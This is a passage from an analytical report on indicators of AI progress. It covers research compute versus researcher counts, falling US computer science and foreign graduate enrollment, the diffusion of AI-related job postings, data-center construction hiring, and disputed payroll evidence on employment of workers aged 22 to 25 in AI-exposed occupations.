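
Researchers also need computing power. A simple way to combine the two is:

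$$\text{research output} \propto R^{\,1-a} \times C^{\,a}$$

Here *R* is the number of researchers, *C* is computing power and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of computing power. Suppose one country has 1.2 times as many top researchers as another, roughly China's lead over the United States at NeurIPS 2025, but only a fifth of the computing power, a figure chosen for illustration. The first country produces 84% as much research as the second if *a* is 0.2, but only 29% as much if *a* is 0.8. The tracker measures only *R*, so people who accept all its figures could still disagree widely about how close China is.

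DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence that *a* is small than it first seemed. The company said training V3 cost about $6 million, but that covered only the final training run, and outside experts estimated the full computing costs at closer to half a billion dollars. The AI Index also finds that American models generally use more computing power for training than Chinese ones, although the largest American labs no longer disclose their figures.

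The world's AI computing capacity has also grown much faster than the number of researchers. It grew 3.3-fold a year after 2022, or about 36-fold in three years, while the number of NeurIPS papers slightly more than doubled. A forecast of AI progress based only on researcher counts would have left out the input that changed most.

The Hoover Institution argues in a summary that US export controls on chips may slow Chinese AI but won't stop it, because China has so many able researchers. That is plausible, but it would be more useful for a forecaster to know how much the controls slow it, which a study of authors' careers can't measure.

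### Fewer foreign students in America

Many AI researchers first came to the United States as graduate students, so student numbers might show changes in migration earlier than conference papers do. In the NSF's fall 2025 survey of science, engineering and health, the number of new full-time master's students on temporary visas fell by 19,903, or 32.5%. Quinn reports that the number starting full-time doctorates fell by 3,841, or 16.2%. Together, these drops were larger than the fall in total graduate enrollment in those fields, which was about 21,800.

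The total number of doctoral students nevertheless rose 1%, to a record 315,100. Changes in new arrivals show up later in the total, as they did in computer science after the dot-com crash.

The decline continued in 2026. In *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026*, Alonso (2026) reports on the Institute of International Education's preliminary survey of about 800 colleges. International graduate enrollment fell 15%, and undergraduate enrollment fell 3%. The number of graduates on optional practical training, which lets them work temporarily in the United States after their degrees, fell 6% after growing 14% in 2025.

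These figures cover many subjects besides AI, and government policy can explain most of the decline. When the institute asked colleges about the causes, 88% named problems with visa applications, 70% travel restrictions, 60% students choosing other countries and 45% cost. For months, the government also stopped processing work-training applications from students whose countries were under its travel ban. It has proposed charging colleges at least $70,000 for each student who applies for the training and, as Stan reports, a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas.

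Proposals like these can reduce enrollment before they take effect, because many students pay for an American degree partly in the hope of an American job. Suppose a master's degree costs $80,000 and staying to work afterwards is worth $200,000. A student who thinks she has a 60% chance of staying expects $120,000 from it, which is more than the degree costs, so she enrolls. If a proposal lowers her estimate to 30%, she expects only $60,000 and goes elsewhere, even though neither AI nor her opinion of it has changed.

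Visas and costs explain the 2025 drop in new foreign graduate students better than cuts to research funding do. American universities pay many doctoral students from research grants, so when grants shrink, departments offer fewer places to Americans and foreigners alike. Master's students more often pay for themselves. If funding cuts had been the main cause, doctoral programs should have suffered most, but the percentage drop in new foreign students was twice as large in master's programs as in doctoral programs. Cuts may still have added to the drop in doctoral students.

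### How to separate the causes

To test whether any of the decline reflects students' views of AI, an analyst can compare groups that policy affects differently. The figures in this example are invented.

| Change in new graduate students | Computing | Other sciences | Gap between fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| On temporary visas | −35% | −28% | 7 points |
| US citizens and permanent residents | −6% | +1% | 7 points |
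| Gap between groups | 29 points | 29 points | |

Foreign students do 29 points worse than Americans in both fields, which suggests a cause that affects only foreigners, such as visa policy. Computing also does seven points worse than other sciences in both groups, which suggests a cause specific to computing, such as a weak job market for graduates. Someone who saw only the −35% figure might have blamed AI for the whole decline.

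The method fails if a policy targets foreigners in particular fields. Since 2020 the United States has restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students in science and technology, which could reduce foreign enrollment in computing more than in fields such as public health.

Comparing destinations avoids that problem. If American visa rules are the cause, some of the missing computing students should enroll in Britain, Singapore or Australia instead. If students everywhere are losing interest in computing, its share of new students should fall in those countries too. The comparison should include several destinations because other governments also change their rules. Canada, for example, has capped student permits since 2024. Only enrollment records from other countries can confirm the opinion of the 60% of colleges that blamed competition from them.

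Carnegie offers two explanations for why more Chinese graduates stay at home: better jobs in China and stricter American visas. Comparing destination countries could help distinguish between them. Better jobs in China should reduce the number going to every foreign country, whereas stricter American visas should shift some graduates from the United States to other countries. Singapore's two main universities have climbed from 25th and 29th to 13th and 16th among employers of NeurIPS authors, which fits the visa explanation. But Singapore may also have hired more people from other countries, so a better test would be to count the Chinese-educated researchers working there.

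If the fall in students harms American AI research, the harm will take time to appear. Most of the master's students missing in fall 2025 would have graduated in 2027, and most of the doctoral students around 2030 or later.

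## Computer science enrollment during the AI boom, 2022 to 2026

American computer science departments are losing domestic students as well as foreign ones. In fall 2025, undergraduate enrollment in the major at four-year colleges fell 8.1%, to about 606,000, and graduate enrollment fell 14.0%, to about 190,000, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). The Washington Post's *Fewer students choose computer science* reports that the undergraduate drop was the largest one-year fall in any major since at least 2020.

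During the dot-com boom, computer science enrollment rose with the industry, then fell after share prices crashed. This time it is falling while AI models improve quickly and the companies that make them keep growing. A forecaster relying on the 1990s pattern would have concluded in late 2025 that the AI boom was over.

### The decline in 2025–26

Each of the Clearinghouse's figures below is the change from the same term a year earlier.

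| Term | Status | Four-year colleges | Mainly associate-degree colleges | Two-year colleges | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | Preliminary | −7.7% | – | −5.8% | −15% |
| Fall 2025 | Final | −8.1% | −3.6% | – | −14.0% |
| Spring 2026 | Final | −8.4% | −9.3% | −11.2% | – |

Computer science enrollment at four-year colleges dropped by 8.4% in spring 2026, about the same rate as in fall 2025. Some reports give 3.6% as the overall decline for fall 2025, but *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (National Student Clearinghouse, 2026) shows that this figure covers only colleges that award some bachelor's degrees but mostly associate degrees, which usually take two years. *Computer science enrollment is plunging, but AI is taking over the rest* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares the 3.6% with the 8.4% at four-year colleges, which makes the decline seem to have more than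 doubled in one term.

The decline got much steeper at colleges that award mainly associate degrees. At four-year colleges, it was still slower than after the dot-com crash, when total enrollment at departments with PhD programs fell an average of about 13% a year for five years.

The Clearinghouse's early estimates rest on partial data. Only about 46% of institutions had reported when it published its fall 2026 estimates, according to *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026). For computer science, though, the previous year's revisions were small. *Preliminary Fall Report Shows Steady Undergraduate Enrollment Growth* (National Student Clearinghouse, 2025) used data from 49.4% of institutions and put the decline in graduate enrollment at 15%, one point too high. The early four-year figure, which *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall*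 (apicciano) relays from the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, was 0.4 points too low.

The estimate of total enrollment growth in all subjects changed more, from an early 2.0% to 1.0% in the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). For undergraduates at private nonprofit four-year colleges, an estimated gain of 0.9% became a loss of 1.6%. A revision of that size would still have left computer science enrollment at four-year colleges down by about 5% in fall 2025.

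### When students turned away

The number of new students changes direction before total enrollment does. In the Taulbee Survey of departments that award PhDs, new computer science majors peaked at 23,712 in fall 2024 and fell 12.9% to 20,664 in fall 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Bachelor's Programs*. Total enrollment in the same 83 departments fell 4.1%, while degrees awarded rose 12.8% to a record. Degree counts will be the last to fall, as they were after 2000.

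The size of the drop in new majors depends heavily on which departments one counts. The Computing Research Association compared 95 departments across all computing fields and found that the number of new bachelor's students had increased by 1.2%. Students choosing computer engineering or information science instead can't explain the difference, because those two fields take in only about a fifth of new computing students and their intake would have had to triple in a year. The two groups of departments must differ in some other way. Total enrollment fell in both groups, so the evidence for a decline is stronger than the evidence for the 12.9% drop in new majors.

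Computer science enrollment may have started falling at the University of California before it fell elsewhere. The university had 12,652 computer science majors in fall 2025, 6% fewer than a year earlier and 9% fewer than two years earlier, TechSpot reports, which implies a small decline in fall 2024. Few people outside California would have noticed. In August 2025, the Computing Research Association still announced on the cover of *Computing Research News* (2025) that bachelor's enrollment in computing "continues to grow", though by then most of the students who would make up the fall 2025 decline had already chosen something else.

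The drop in new students probably didn't cause the whole national fall. If a college has four classes of equal size and the newest is 12.9% smaller than the one it replaces, total enrollment falls by only about 3%. For the total to fall 8.1%, the newest class would have to be about a third smaller. Either intake fell much more at colleges without PhD programs, many students already in the major left it, or colleges moved whole programs into other categories.

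### Students under new labels

Some of the students missing from computer science are studying much the same material in data science and data analytics, which received their own codes in the federal classification of subjects in 2020. By fall 2025, nearly 80,000 undergraduate and graduate students were enrolled in these subjects. The Washington Post counted more than 35,000, up from a few hundred in 2020, but its count appears to cover only undergraduates at four-year colleges.

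Data science enrollment is growing too slowly to account for most of the decline. It grows by about 7,000 undergraduates a year on average, while computer science lost about 54,000 in a single year. Even if data science had grown twice as fast as usual in 2025, the added students would have equaled only about a quarter of that loss, and some of them would never have chosen computer science.

Specialized majors in AI, robotics and cybersecurity are harder to account for. Slashdot's *Fewer US College Students Major in CS. More Choose Data Science, Engineering* quotes a passage from the Post saying that some of them count as computer science in the national data and others don't. Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* describes a survey of computing departments in which AI programs grew at 56% of institutions and cybersecurity programs at 58%. Government Technology's *CS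 Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s* reports that San Diego was the only University of California campus where computer science didn't shrink, and the only one that had launched an AI major. This suggests that a new name can bring students back to a similar curriculum, though a single campus is weak evidence.

### Foreign students

Visa policy can explain much of the drop in graduate enrollment but very little of the drop among undergraduates. Foreign students make up only 13% of computer science undergraduates at the departments in the Taulbee Survey. Across all subjects, the number of foreign undergraduates at US colleges rose 3.2% in fall 2025. Encoura, a company that surveys prospective students, found that interest in computer science had declined among Americans as well as foreigners.

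Foreign students often make up the majority of the intake in computer science master's programs. Total enrollment in these programs fell by about 26% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which attributes the drop to smaller intakes, visa problems and the graduation of the large classes that entered in 2021 and 2022.

The Clearinghouse's count of the loss of foreign graduate students is probably far too low. It recorded a drop of about 10,000 across all subjects, while computer science alone lost about 31,000 graduate students. But its percentages imply that it identifies only about 325,000 foreign students at all levels, and US institutions hosted nearly 1.2 million in 2024–25, according to AACRAO's *2025 Data and the Global Student Trajectory*. The larger figure includes graduates working under their student visas, but even allowing for them,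 the Clearinghouse must miss many foreign students.

In fall 2026, new caps on federal loans to graduate students became another possible cause of lower enrollment. Master's enrollment across all subjects fell 3.7%, and the Clearinghouse's research director, Matthew Holsapple, told reporters that the data could not show whether the caps were responsible. The caps can't explain the 14.0% drop in computer science enrollment in 2025, because it came a year before they took effect.

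### Layoffs, pay and AI

The two main suspected causes of the decline in undergraduate enrollment are a weak technology job market and AI that can do junior programmers' work. Neither had a quick effect. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and large technology companies laid off many thousands of people in 2022 and 2023, but the class that started in fall 2024 was still the largest of the period at the departments in the Taulbee Survey.

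A delay of two or three years is normal because students often learn about the job market from recent graduates. The layoffs therefore remain a plausible cause of the decline in 2025. They are a less obvious reason for it to continue into 2026, though technology companies also cut more than 100,000 jobs in 2025, according to the newsletter techunpacked. Students also avoided computer science for years after hiring recovered from the dot-com crash.

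The pay advantage of a computer science degree had also been shrinking since well before ChatGPT. In 2016 a new computer science graduate earned roughly $19,000 more than a mechanical engineering graduate from the same school, but by 2024 the gap was less than $10,000, according to Revelio Labs, a company that analyzes employment data. Over about the same period, the number of computer science degrees that US colleges awarded each year more than doubled, from about 56,000 to 122,000. The cobweb model predicts that such large classes will lower pay and discourage later students from choosing the major, even if AI has no effect.

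The effects of AI and layoffs on enrollment are hard to separate because both make programming look like a worse career, and so both would push students from computer science toward subjects with better prospects. Engineering enrollment rose 7.3% in fall 2025, with mechanical up 11% and electrical up 14%. One student told the Post that he had chosen mechanical engineering mainly for a different reason, that computer science had become so competitive.

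Restrictions on entry, which contributed to the decline of the 1980s, are a less likely cause this time. Departments did lose professors in 2025, but Encoura found that interest had already fallen among high-school students, which a shortage of college places would not have caused. Only 1% of sophomores were interested in computer science, compared with 4% two years earlier.

### Do students avoid subjects that AI can do?

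If AI is causing the decline in computer science enrollment, other subjects that lead to work AI can do should be losing students too. Three analyses test this, and their results conflict mostly because they measure exposure to AI differently.

The economist Jacob Light of Stanford's Hoover Institution used the contents of courses. Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, took pairs of words such as "analyze data" and "write essays" from course descriptions at 1,019 US colleges. He then matched them with earlier ratings of which work tasks GPT-4 could speed up. A subject is highly exposed if its courses teach many such tasks. In simplified form, his enrollment regression is:

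$$\ln(\text{enrollment}_{c,s,t}) = \sum_{y} \beta_y \times \text{exposure}_s \times [t = y] + \text{controls}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the number of places students took in subject *s* at college *c* in year *t*. Each *β* shows how much enrollment in more exposed subjects changed between 2022–23 and year *y*, compared with less exposed subjects at the same college. The coefficients were close to zero before ChatGPT, turned negative in 2023–24 and reached about −0.015 by 2025–26, so a subject one standard deviation more exposed had lost about 1.5% more of its enrollment. Light gives the gap between sociology and computer science as an example of a difference that large.

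Computer science classes shrank by about 4.6% at the average college in 2025–26 alone, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. That is three times the 1.5% decline associated with the difference in AI exposure between sociology and computer science, so something more specific than exposure must have contributed. Part of the 1.5% also comes from English and other writing-heavy subjects, which were losing students long before ChatGPT.

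Light is cautious about causes. According to The Next Web, he considers five possible: fewer junior programming jobs, doubts about the value of the degree, weaker preparation in mathematics, demographic changes linked to immigration, and the growth of data science. He can't separate them with his data. AI could have both raised enrollment, by making exposed courses easier to pass, and lowered it, by making the skills look less valuable. Light counts places in classes, which non-majors also take, so his 4.6% isn't directly comparable with the Clearinghouse's 8.1%. In his data, computer science enrollment in 2025–26 was still above its 2022 level.

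Goldman Sachs economists found a clearer pattern, according to *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They scored more than 180 majors by the risk that AI would automate the jobs recent graduates held between 2022 and 2024. Computer science was among the riskiest majors, and pharmacy and nursing were among the safest. In 2025–26, computer science and computer programming each lost more than 10% of their students, while healthcare and engineering gained about 3% on average. There was no such pattern before 2024–25.

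Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found almost the opposite. They sorted 39 groups of degrees by how exposed the jobs their graduates usually hold were to AI. Enrollment in the most exposed fifth was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, but most of those eight years came before ChatGPT, so that comparison is weak evidence of how students react to AI. Between 2024 and 2025, a more relevant period, enrollment tended to grow less in more exposed degrees, though the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance. Total enrollment in the most exposed degrees still grew slightly.

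The disagreement with Goldman Sachs is largely about engineering. Eckhardt and Goldschlag class engineering as highly exposed to AI, so its growth offsets the losses in computer science. Lichtenberg describes it as one of the safer subjects, so its growth looks like students moving away from subjects exposed to AI. Exposure scores count the tasks AI could help with, but they don't show whether employers will then need fewer engineers or get more work from each one.

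The choice of data science over computer science is even harder to explain as a move away from AI. Statistics and data science rank with computer science as the most exposed fields by Light's measure, and Goldman Sachs also puts statistics near the top, so students who make this choice are not moving to safer work by either measure. They may think that "data science" sounds more useful in an AI company than "computer science".

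### Asking the students

In a US poll by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 42% of bachelor's students said they had reconsidered their choice of degree because of AI, and 16% said they had already changed their field of study. The poll didn't ask whether AI had pushed them toward computer science or away from it, so both figures could include students who moved in either direction.

In the Netherlands, AI seems to have mattered less. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 410 students in computing programs at 23 Dutch institutions, including 86 high-school pupils, and concluded that AI had had minimal influence on the pupils' decisions about whether to pursue computing. But all 86 had already chosen informatics as an optional subject, so the survey missed anyone AI had put off before then. The pupils were also less worried about AI than the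 college and university students, perhaps because they were further from looking for a job.

Enrollment figures from China would better test whether AI is driving students away from computing. Chinese students can use AI models nearly as good as the American ones, but American layoffs and visa rules affect them much less. A fall in Chinese computing enrollment would make AI a more convincing explanation for the American decline, while continued growth would make the American job market the more likely cause.

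### What the decline tracks

The evidence best fits a change in students' opinion of the jobs a computer science degree leads to. AI has probably contributed to that change, along with layoffs, lower relative pay and record numbers of graduates. Students could be wrong about their prospects, as many were in 2005.

The decline came very late as a sign of technical progress. The first clear national evidence appeared in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT, when anyone could already test AI's coding ability directly. Students who start in 2026 have to guess what AI will be able to do in 2030, but they have little to go on beyond the products and news stories that everyone sees. To the extent that AI caused the decline, enrollment is a lagging indicator of what AI can do, and perhaps a coincident indicator of its spread into junior programming jobs.

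The relationship between enrollment and AI progress also reversed within a single boom. New computer science majors increased from 2022 to 2024, when AI was improving quickly, then decreased after 2024 even though AI kept improving. A forecaster who fitted a model to data from 1995 to 2024 would have concluded that more students meant a stronger industry, and would have misread 2025. The relationship probably changed because building the web required large numbers of new programmers, while AI companies sell a product that can do part of a new programmer's job. The new relationship may not last either, since students might return to computer science if graduates' pay recovers, regardless of AI progress.

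### Graduates around 2030

Enrollment is more useful for predicting how many graduates there will be. Intake at the Taulbee departments peaked in fall 2024, and most of those students will graduate around 2028, so the number of bachelor's degrees should start to fall from about 2029. It may fall a little faster than the intake did. Of the computer science bachelor's students who started college in fall 2024, 85.0% were still in college a year later, the lowest share among the ten largest fields, compared with 93.1% in engineering. If demand for programmers has recovered by 2029, employers will be competing for far fewer new graduates.

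The supply of researchers depends more on doctoral programs. At 63 departments covered by the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, applications rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025, but the number of new computer science doctoral students fell 15% in 2025, to 1,446. The departments had far more applicants than places, so cuts to research funding and visa problems are more likely causes than doubts about AI. Applications from abroad may now be falling too. The Association of American Universities reported that doctoral admissions in all subjects fell 15% at 55 leading universities in fall 2026, and foreign applications fell 21%.

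A doctorate takes five years or more, so these smaller classes will produce fewer new researchers from about 2030. The drop will probably be moderate, because the 2025 intake was still 18% larger than the 2020 intake. If computer science intake fell by the same 15% in 2026, about 1,230 students started that year at the 63 departments, nearly the same number as in 2020. The US supply of new researchers would then return to roughly its level before the growth of the early 2020s.

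About 61% of new PhDs in computing take jobs in industry, so a fall in their number would leave AI companies somewhat short of researchers, unless AI is doing much of the companies' research by then. Nearly two-thirds of the students who started computer science doctorates in 2025 came from abroad, so a change in visa policy could affect the number of new researchers in 2031 more than any change in American teenagers' views of the subject.

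## Regional and entry-level job markets during the AI boom

The students who turned away from computer science were mostly judging its job prospects. Job postings and payroll records measure the job market more directly, and they show which places and age groups a new technology reaches first. The longest such record is in *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024), which traced 1,286 technologies, from the hard disk drive to the self-driving car, through American patents, company statements and job advertisements.

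### How jobs leave the places that invented a technology

The economists collected the two-word phrases in about three million patents that US inventors filed between 1976 and 2014. They dropped phrases already in common use before 1970 and, of the rest, kept those that appeared in heavily cited patents. Then they used the layout of Wikipedia pages to separate technologies from problems such as "greenhouse gases" and management terms such as "performance metrics".

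A technology counts as having emerged in the first year when it has at least 100 citation-weighted patents and goes on to grow by at least 10% a year for five years. Its pioneer locations are the urban areas that together accounted for at least half of its early patents. For machine learning, these are New York, Seattle, San Jose and San Francisco.

Transcripts of 321,373 earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies talk to investors, showed which technologies mattered to business. Silicon Valley and the corridor from Boston to Washington account for 56% of the pioneer locations of the most discussed ones. Finally, the economists searched roughly 200 million online job postings, nearly all from the 2010s, and found 51 million that mentioned at least one of the technologies. For each urban area they calculated:

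$$\text{normalized share} = \frac{\text{area's share of the technology's postings}}{\text{area's share of all postings}}$$

A value of 2 means that an area has twice as many of these postings as its size would predict. If every area had a value of 1, the technology would have spread evenly. The economists measured unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It falls each year by 1.85% of its starting level, which implies that the jobs will be evenly spread after about 54 years. Comparing old technologies with new ones, instead of following each over time, gives 82 years. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the ten years of postings, so "several decades" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

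When a major technology emerges, pioneer locations have a normalized share 108 percentage points higher than elsewhere. The gap closes by 3.2 points a year, so it would last about 34 years. Across all the technologies, the lead lasts about 45 years in occupations where most people have degrees and 31 years in those where few do.

The economists also separated jobs that involve developing or producing a technology from jobs that only use it. The jobs that only use it spread about two and a half times as fast. People who checked a sample by hand found that the sorting was right only about two-thirds of the time. Such errors make the two groups look more alike, so the true gap is probably larger.

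The mix of skills also changes slowly. In the year a technology emerges, 57.1% of the postings are for work that requires a degree, judging by the education of people already in those occupations. Thirty years later the figure is still 50.2%, in a country where about 30% of people had degrees in 2015. A cluster of development jobs is therefore weak evidence of how far a technology has spread, while the appearance of ordinary jobs far from the pioneer locations is a sign that its spread is well under way.

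The method can't give early warning of a new technology because its definition of emergence requires five more years of growth. If patents on large language models began rising rapidly in 2023, nobody using it could confirm their emergence before 2028.

### Patents, corporate talk and hiring

*The Diffusion of Disruptive Technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, looked at 29 technologies that had become much more common topics in earnings calls. The share of companies discussing a technology had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of job postings mentioning it, and 0.80 with patents. These correlations compare the same years, so they don't show which measure moved first.

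The economists also recorded two dates for each technology, the year its share of patents reached half its peak and the year its share of earnings calls reached a tenth of its peak.

| Technology | Date by patents | Date by earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and AI | 2005 | 2015 |
| Fingerprint sensors | 2005 | 2011 |
| Computer vision | 2006 | 2008 |
| Cloud computing | 2011 | 2008 |
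| Smart devices | 2010 | 2005 |

For 13 of the 29 technologies, executives were already discussing them on earnings calls when the transcripts begin in 2002, so the date the discussion began is unknown. Among the other 16, patents came first in ten cases and discussion in four, with two ties. The threshold for discussion is lower, which makes it look earlier and understates the lead of patents. But the economists took all their phrases from influential patents and kept only those that later became common in earnings calls, which favors technologies where patents came first. It is hard to know which of these opposing biases is larger.

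Hiring has no comparable date, because the job postings data start in 2007 and have a gap in 2008 and 2009. The data support only a loose order, in which patents usually come first and executives' talk and hiring follow at about the same time. Executives' talk about AI took off about three years after the ImageNet result of 2012. If hiring outside the research labs rose along with that talk, it also lagged the technical advance.

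### The share of postings that mention AI

In December 2025, 4.2% of US job postings on the website Indeed mentioned AI or a related term, a record at the time, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the company's research group. The group reported that the share had risen to nearly 5% by the end of February 2026.

AI hiring rose and fell before reaching that record. The number of postings mentioning AI almost tripled between February 2020 and March 2022, mostly because companies wanted data scientists and people who could build machine learning models. Hiring for those roles then dropped, and so did the share of postings mentioning AI. The share didn't rise again until mid-2023, when employers started asking for generative AI skills. It was falling in the months when OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released ChatGPT, so a forecaster who relied on it would have thought AI was declining.

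The record share is also partly due to weak hiring elsewhere. At the end of 2025, postings mentioning AI were 134% above their February 2020 level but still below their early 2022 peak. Total postings were only 6% above their February 2020 level and had fallen 5.2% in a year. Even if AI postings had stayed flat during 2025, their share would have risen by about a twentieth.

The figures for single occupations are more useful. In marketing, the share of postings that mention AI grew from 8.4% to 14.9% during 2025, and in human resources it doubled to 8.8%. Marketing departments don't develop AI, so this is a fairly direct sign of diffusion. But diffusion is far from complete. Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines* reports that 1% of companies account for 90% of AI-related postings, and that 95% of employers have none.

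However, a mention of AI in a job posting is weak evidence that the job involves using it. Indeed Hiring Lab found that roughly a quarter of postings that mentioned AI gave little idea of how the job would use it. Employees may also use a chatbot every day in a job whose advertisement never mentioned AI. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, accepts that postings miss such informal use, but shows that mentions of generative AI in postings and in earnings calls are high in the same industries.

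Schubert's main result suggests caution in using AI job postings to measure AI progress. He studied companies that had come under pressure to offer remote work in 2021 and 2022 because other employers in their local job markets were offering it. A ten-percentage-point rise in remote hiring led to a 0.4-point rise in the share of their postings that mentioned generative AI in 2023 and 2024. He attributes this to the data systems and technical staff these companies had already invested in because of remote work. Two companies with access to the same models can therefore post very different numbers of AI jobs because they adopted remote work to different degrees during the pandemic.

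### San Francisco and Silicon Valley

San Francisco and San Jose are pioneer locations for machine learning, so they should keep more than their share of AI development jobs for many years. In Bloom and colleagues' data, AI postings were most overrepresented in San Jose. Los Alamos came a close second, which shows how easily one big laboratory can put a small town near the top of such a ranking.

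Some of the Bay Area's AI jobs exist because companies from elsewhere moved their hiring there. Bloom and colleagues describe two large Detroit carmakers that shifted many of their job postings for work on self-driving cars towards the places that pioneered the technology, particularly Silicon Valley. A count of Bay Area postings would have shown growth, although part of it was relocation.

Total employment in the Bay Area is too broad a measure to detect the frontier labs' growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 9,800 employees at their latest counts in 2026. Even if all of them worked in the Bay Area, they would equal only 7% of the high-tech jobs that Silicon Valley lost after the dot-com crash. A round of layoffs at one older technology company could hide several years of the labs' growth.

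Rents may respond more visibly than employment, since a few thousand people with valuable shares can bid up scarce housing without changing the total number of jobs. But rents would then track share prices. Office leasing could be a leading indicator of headcount, because a company usually signs for space before it hires the people to fill it. It would still measure the boom rather than AI progress itself, and companies sign leases based on forecasts that can be wrong.

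### Building the data centers

Hiring of electricians and construction workers is more likely to come before technical progress. A lab can't train a model in a data center until it is built, so hiring at the site must start before the computing does, often by a year or more. Construction jobs near data centers should therefore rise before the supply of computing power, which is one of the main inputs to AI research.

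Interpreting a rise in these jobs is harder than it looks, because construction employment depends on how much capacity builders are adding and not on how much exists. In simplified form:

$$\text{construction workers}_t = n \times (K_{t+1} - K_t)$$

Suppose a country's data centers have 10 gigawatts of electrical capacity, and adding a gigawatt in a year always takes the same number of workers. If crews add 5 gigawatts every year, construction employment stays constant, but capacity grows by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. To keep capacity growing at 50% a year, the number of workers would also have to grow at 50% a year.

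Employment of electricians can be expected to rise rapidly even if computing capacity keeps growing at the same pace as before. Only an increase in its growth rate would suggest that the supply of computing was accelerating. Better chips complicate this inference because they add computing power without requiring more electricians.

The supply of computing can accelerate without research accelerating. Labs use much of their capacity to serve customers, so new data centers may reflect expected sales, which are part of the spread of AI use rather than research progress. Labs also sign many of their computing contracts in advance, so reports of those contracts usually appear before builders hire most of the electricians. Local hiring can then confirm that a planned site is going ahead.

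Some published series mix these workers with others. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports headcount in "AI-related roles", which range from AI engineers to data center construction workers. A forecaster would want separate counts, since the engineers design models and the construction workers build the data centers where later models will run.

### Workers aged 22 to 25

The most disputed labor-market evidence concerns young people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. The August 2026 version follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that were in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

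The three economists sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, using ratings made with GPT-4 of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure combines the two:

$$\text{shortfall} = 1 - \frac{1 - 0.11}{1 + 0.10} \approx 19\%$$

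Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that AI eliminated a fifth of the exposed ones. Total employment in this age group was only 1.9% lower than in 2022. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

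Employers have mostly hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI rather than dismissing more of them. The decline in their employment is also concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment of young people was flat or rising, although this second pattern is less clear in more recent usage data. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce that difference.

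### How much of the gap is due to AI

Critics objected as soon as the first version of the study came out in August 2025, as Fortune (2026) recounts. The most damaging evidence is now in the study itself. The economists compared how much employment changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations and in the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between the two. These are the results for ages 22 to 25, from firms in the data since 2018:

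| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Adjusting for higher interest rates, a popular alternative explanation, barely changes the gap. Adjusting for education halves it, and what remains is less than twice its standard error, so it could plausibly be zero. The regression can't distinguish between two explanations for this. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, who happen to work in exposed jobs. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

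A second weakness is that employment trends in exposed and less exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, when office workers were more likely than others to keep their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, so the later fall can't simply be a return to normal.

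A third objection is that hiring has slowed for everyone while layoffs have stayed low. People in exposed occupations often start work at 22 or later, after college, so a general hiring slowdown would hit them at that age. But the economists also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, which this argument doesn't predict.

The ADP sample has too many large firms and too much manufacturing to represent the whole economy. It may also include too few start-ups, which matters if young programmers have gone to new AI companies. National surveys show a smaller gap in the same direction.

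The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which publishes the payroll study, summarizes two outside studies. Johnston and Makridis used US data through 2024 and found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. This is evidence against the idea that AI destroys jobs overall, but it doesn't contradict the payroll study, since a sector can hire more experienced people while taking on fewer beginners. Tucker compared hiring across industry-state combinations and found that those exposed to AI hired fewer early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT appeared. In the adjusted results, some of that trend may have begun earlier.

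The speed of the drop in Tucker's data is a reason to doubt that companies' use of AI caused it. Very few companies could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within months of its release. Either employers cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or something else was already reducing hiring.

AI has probably contributed to the gap, since the split between the two kinds of AI use and the difference between young and experienced workers are hard to explain otherwise. The size of its contribution is unknown, and 19% is better read as an upper estimate of its effect.

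### Expectations and adoption

Revelio Labs tries to separate employers' expectations of AI from their actual use of it. It finds that postings for junior staff in exposed occupations have fallen since late 2022 whether or not the employer has deployed AI tools. Revelio interprets this as employers anticipating AI's effects, but the same pattern would appear if the cause had nothing to do with AI, so the finding supports the skeptics' view about as well as Revelio's.

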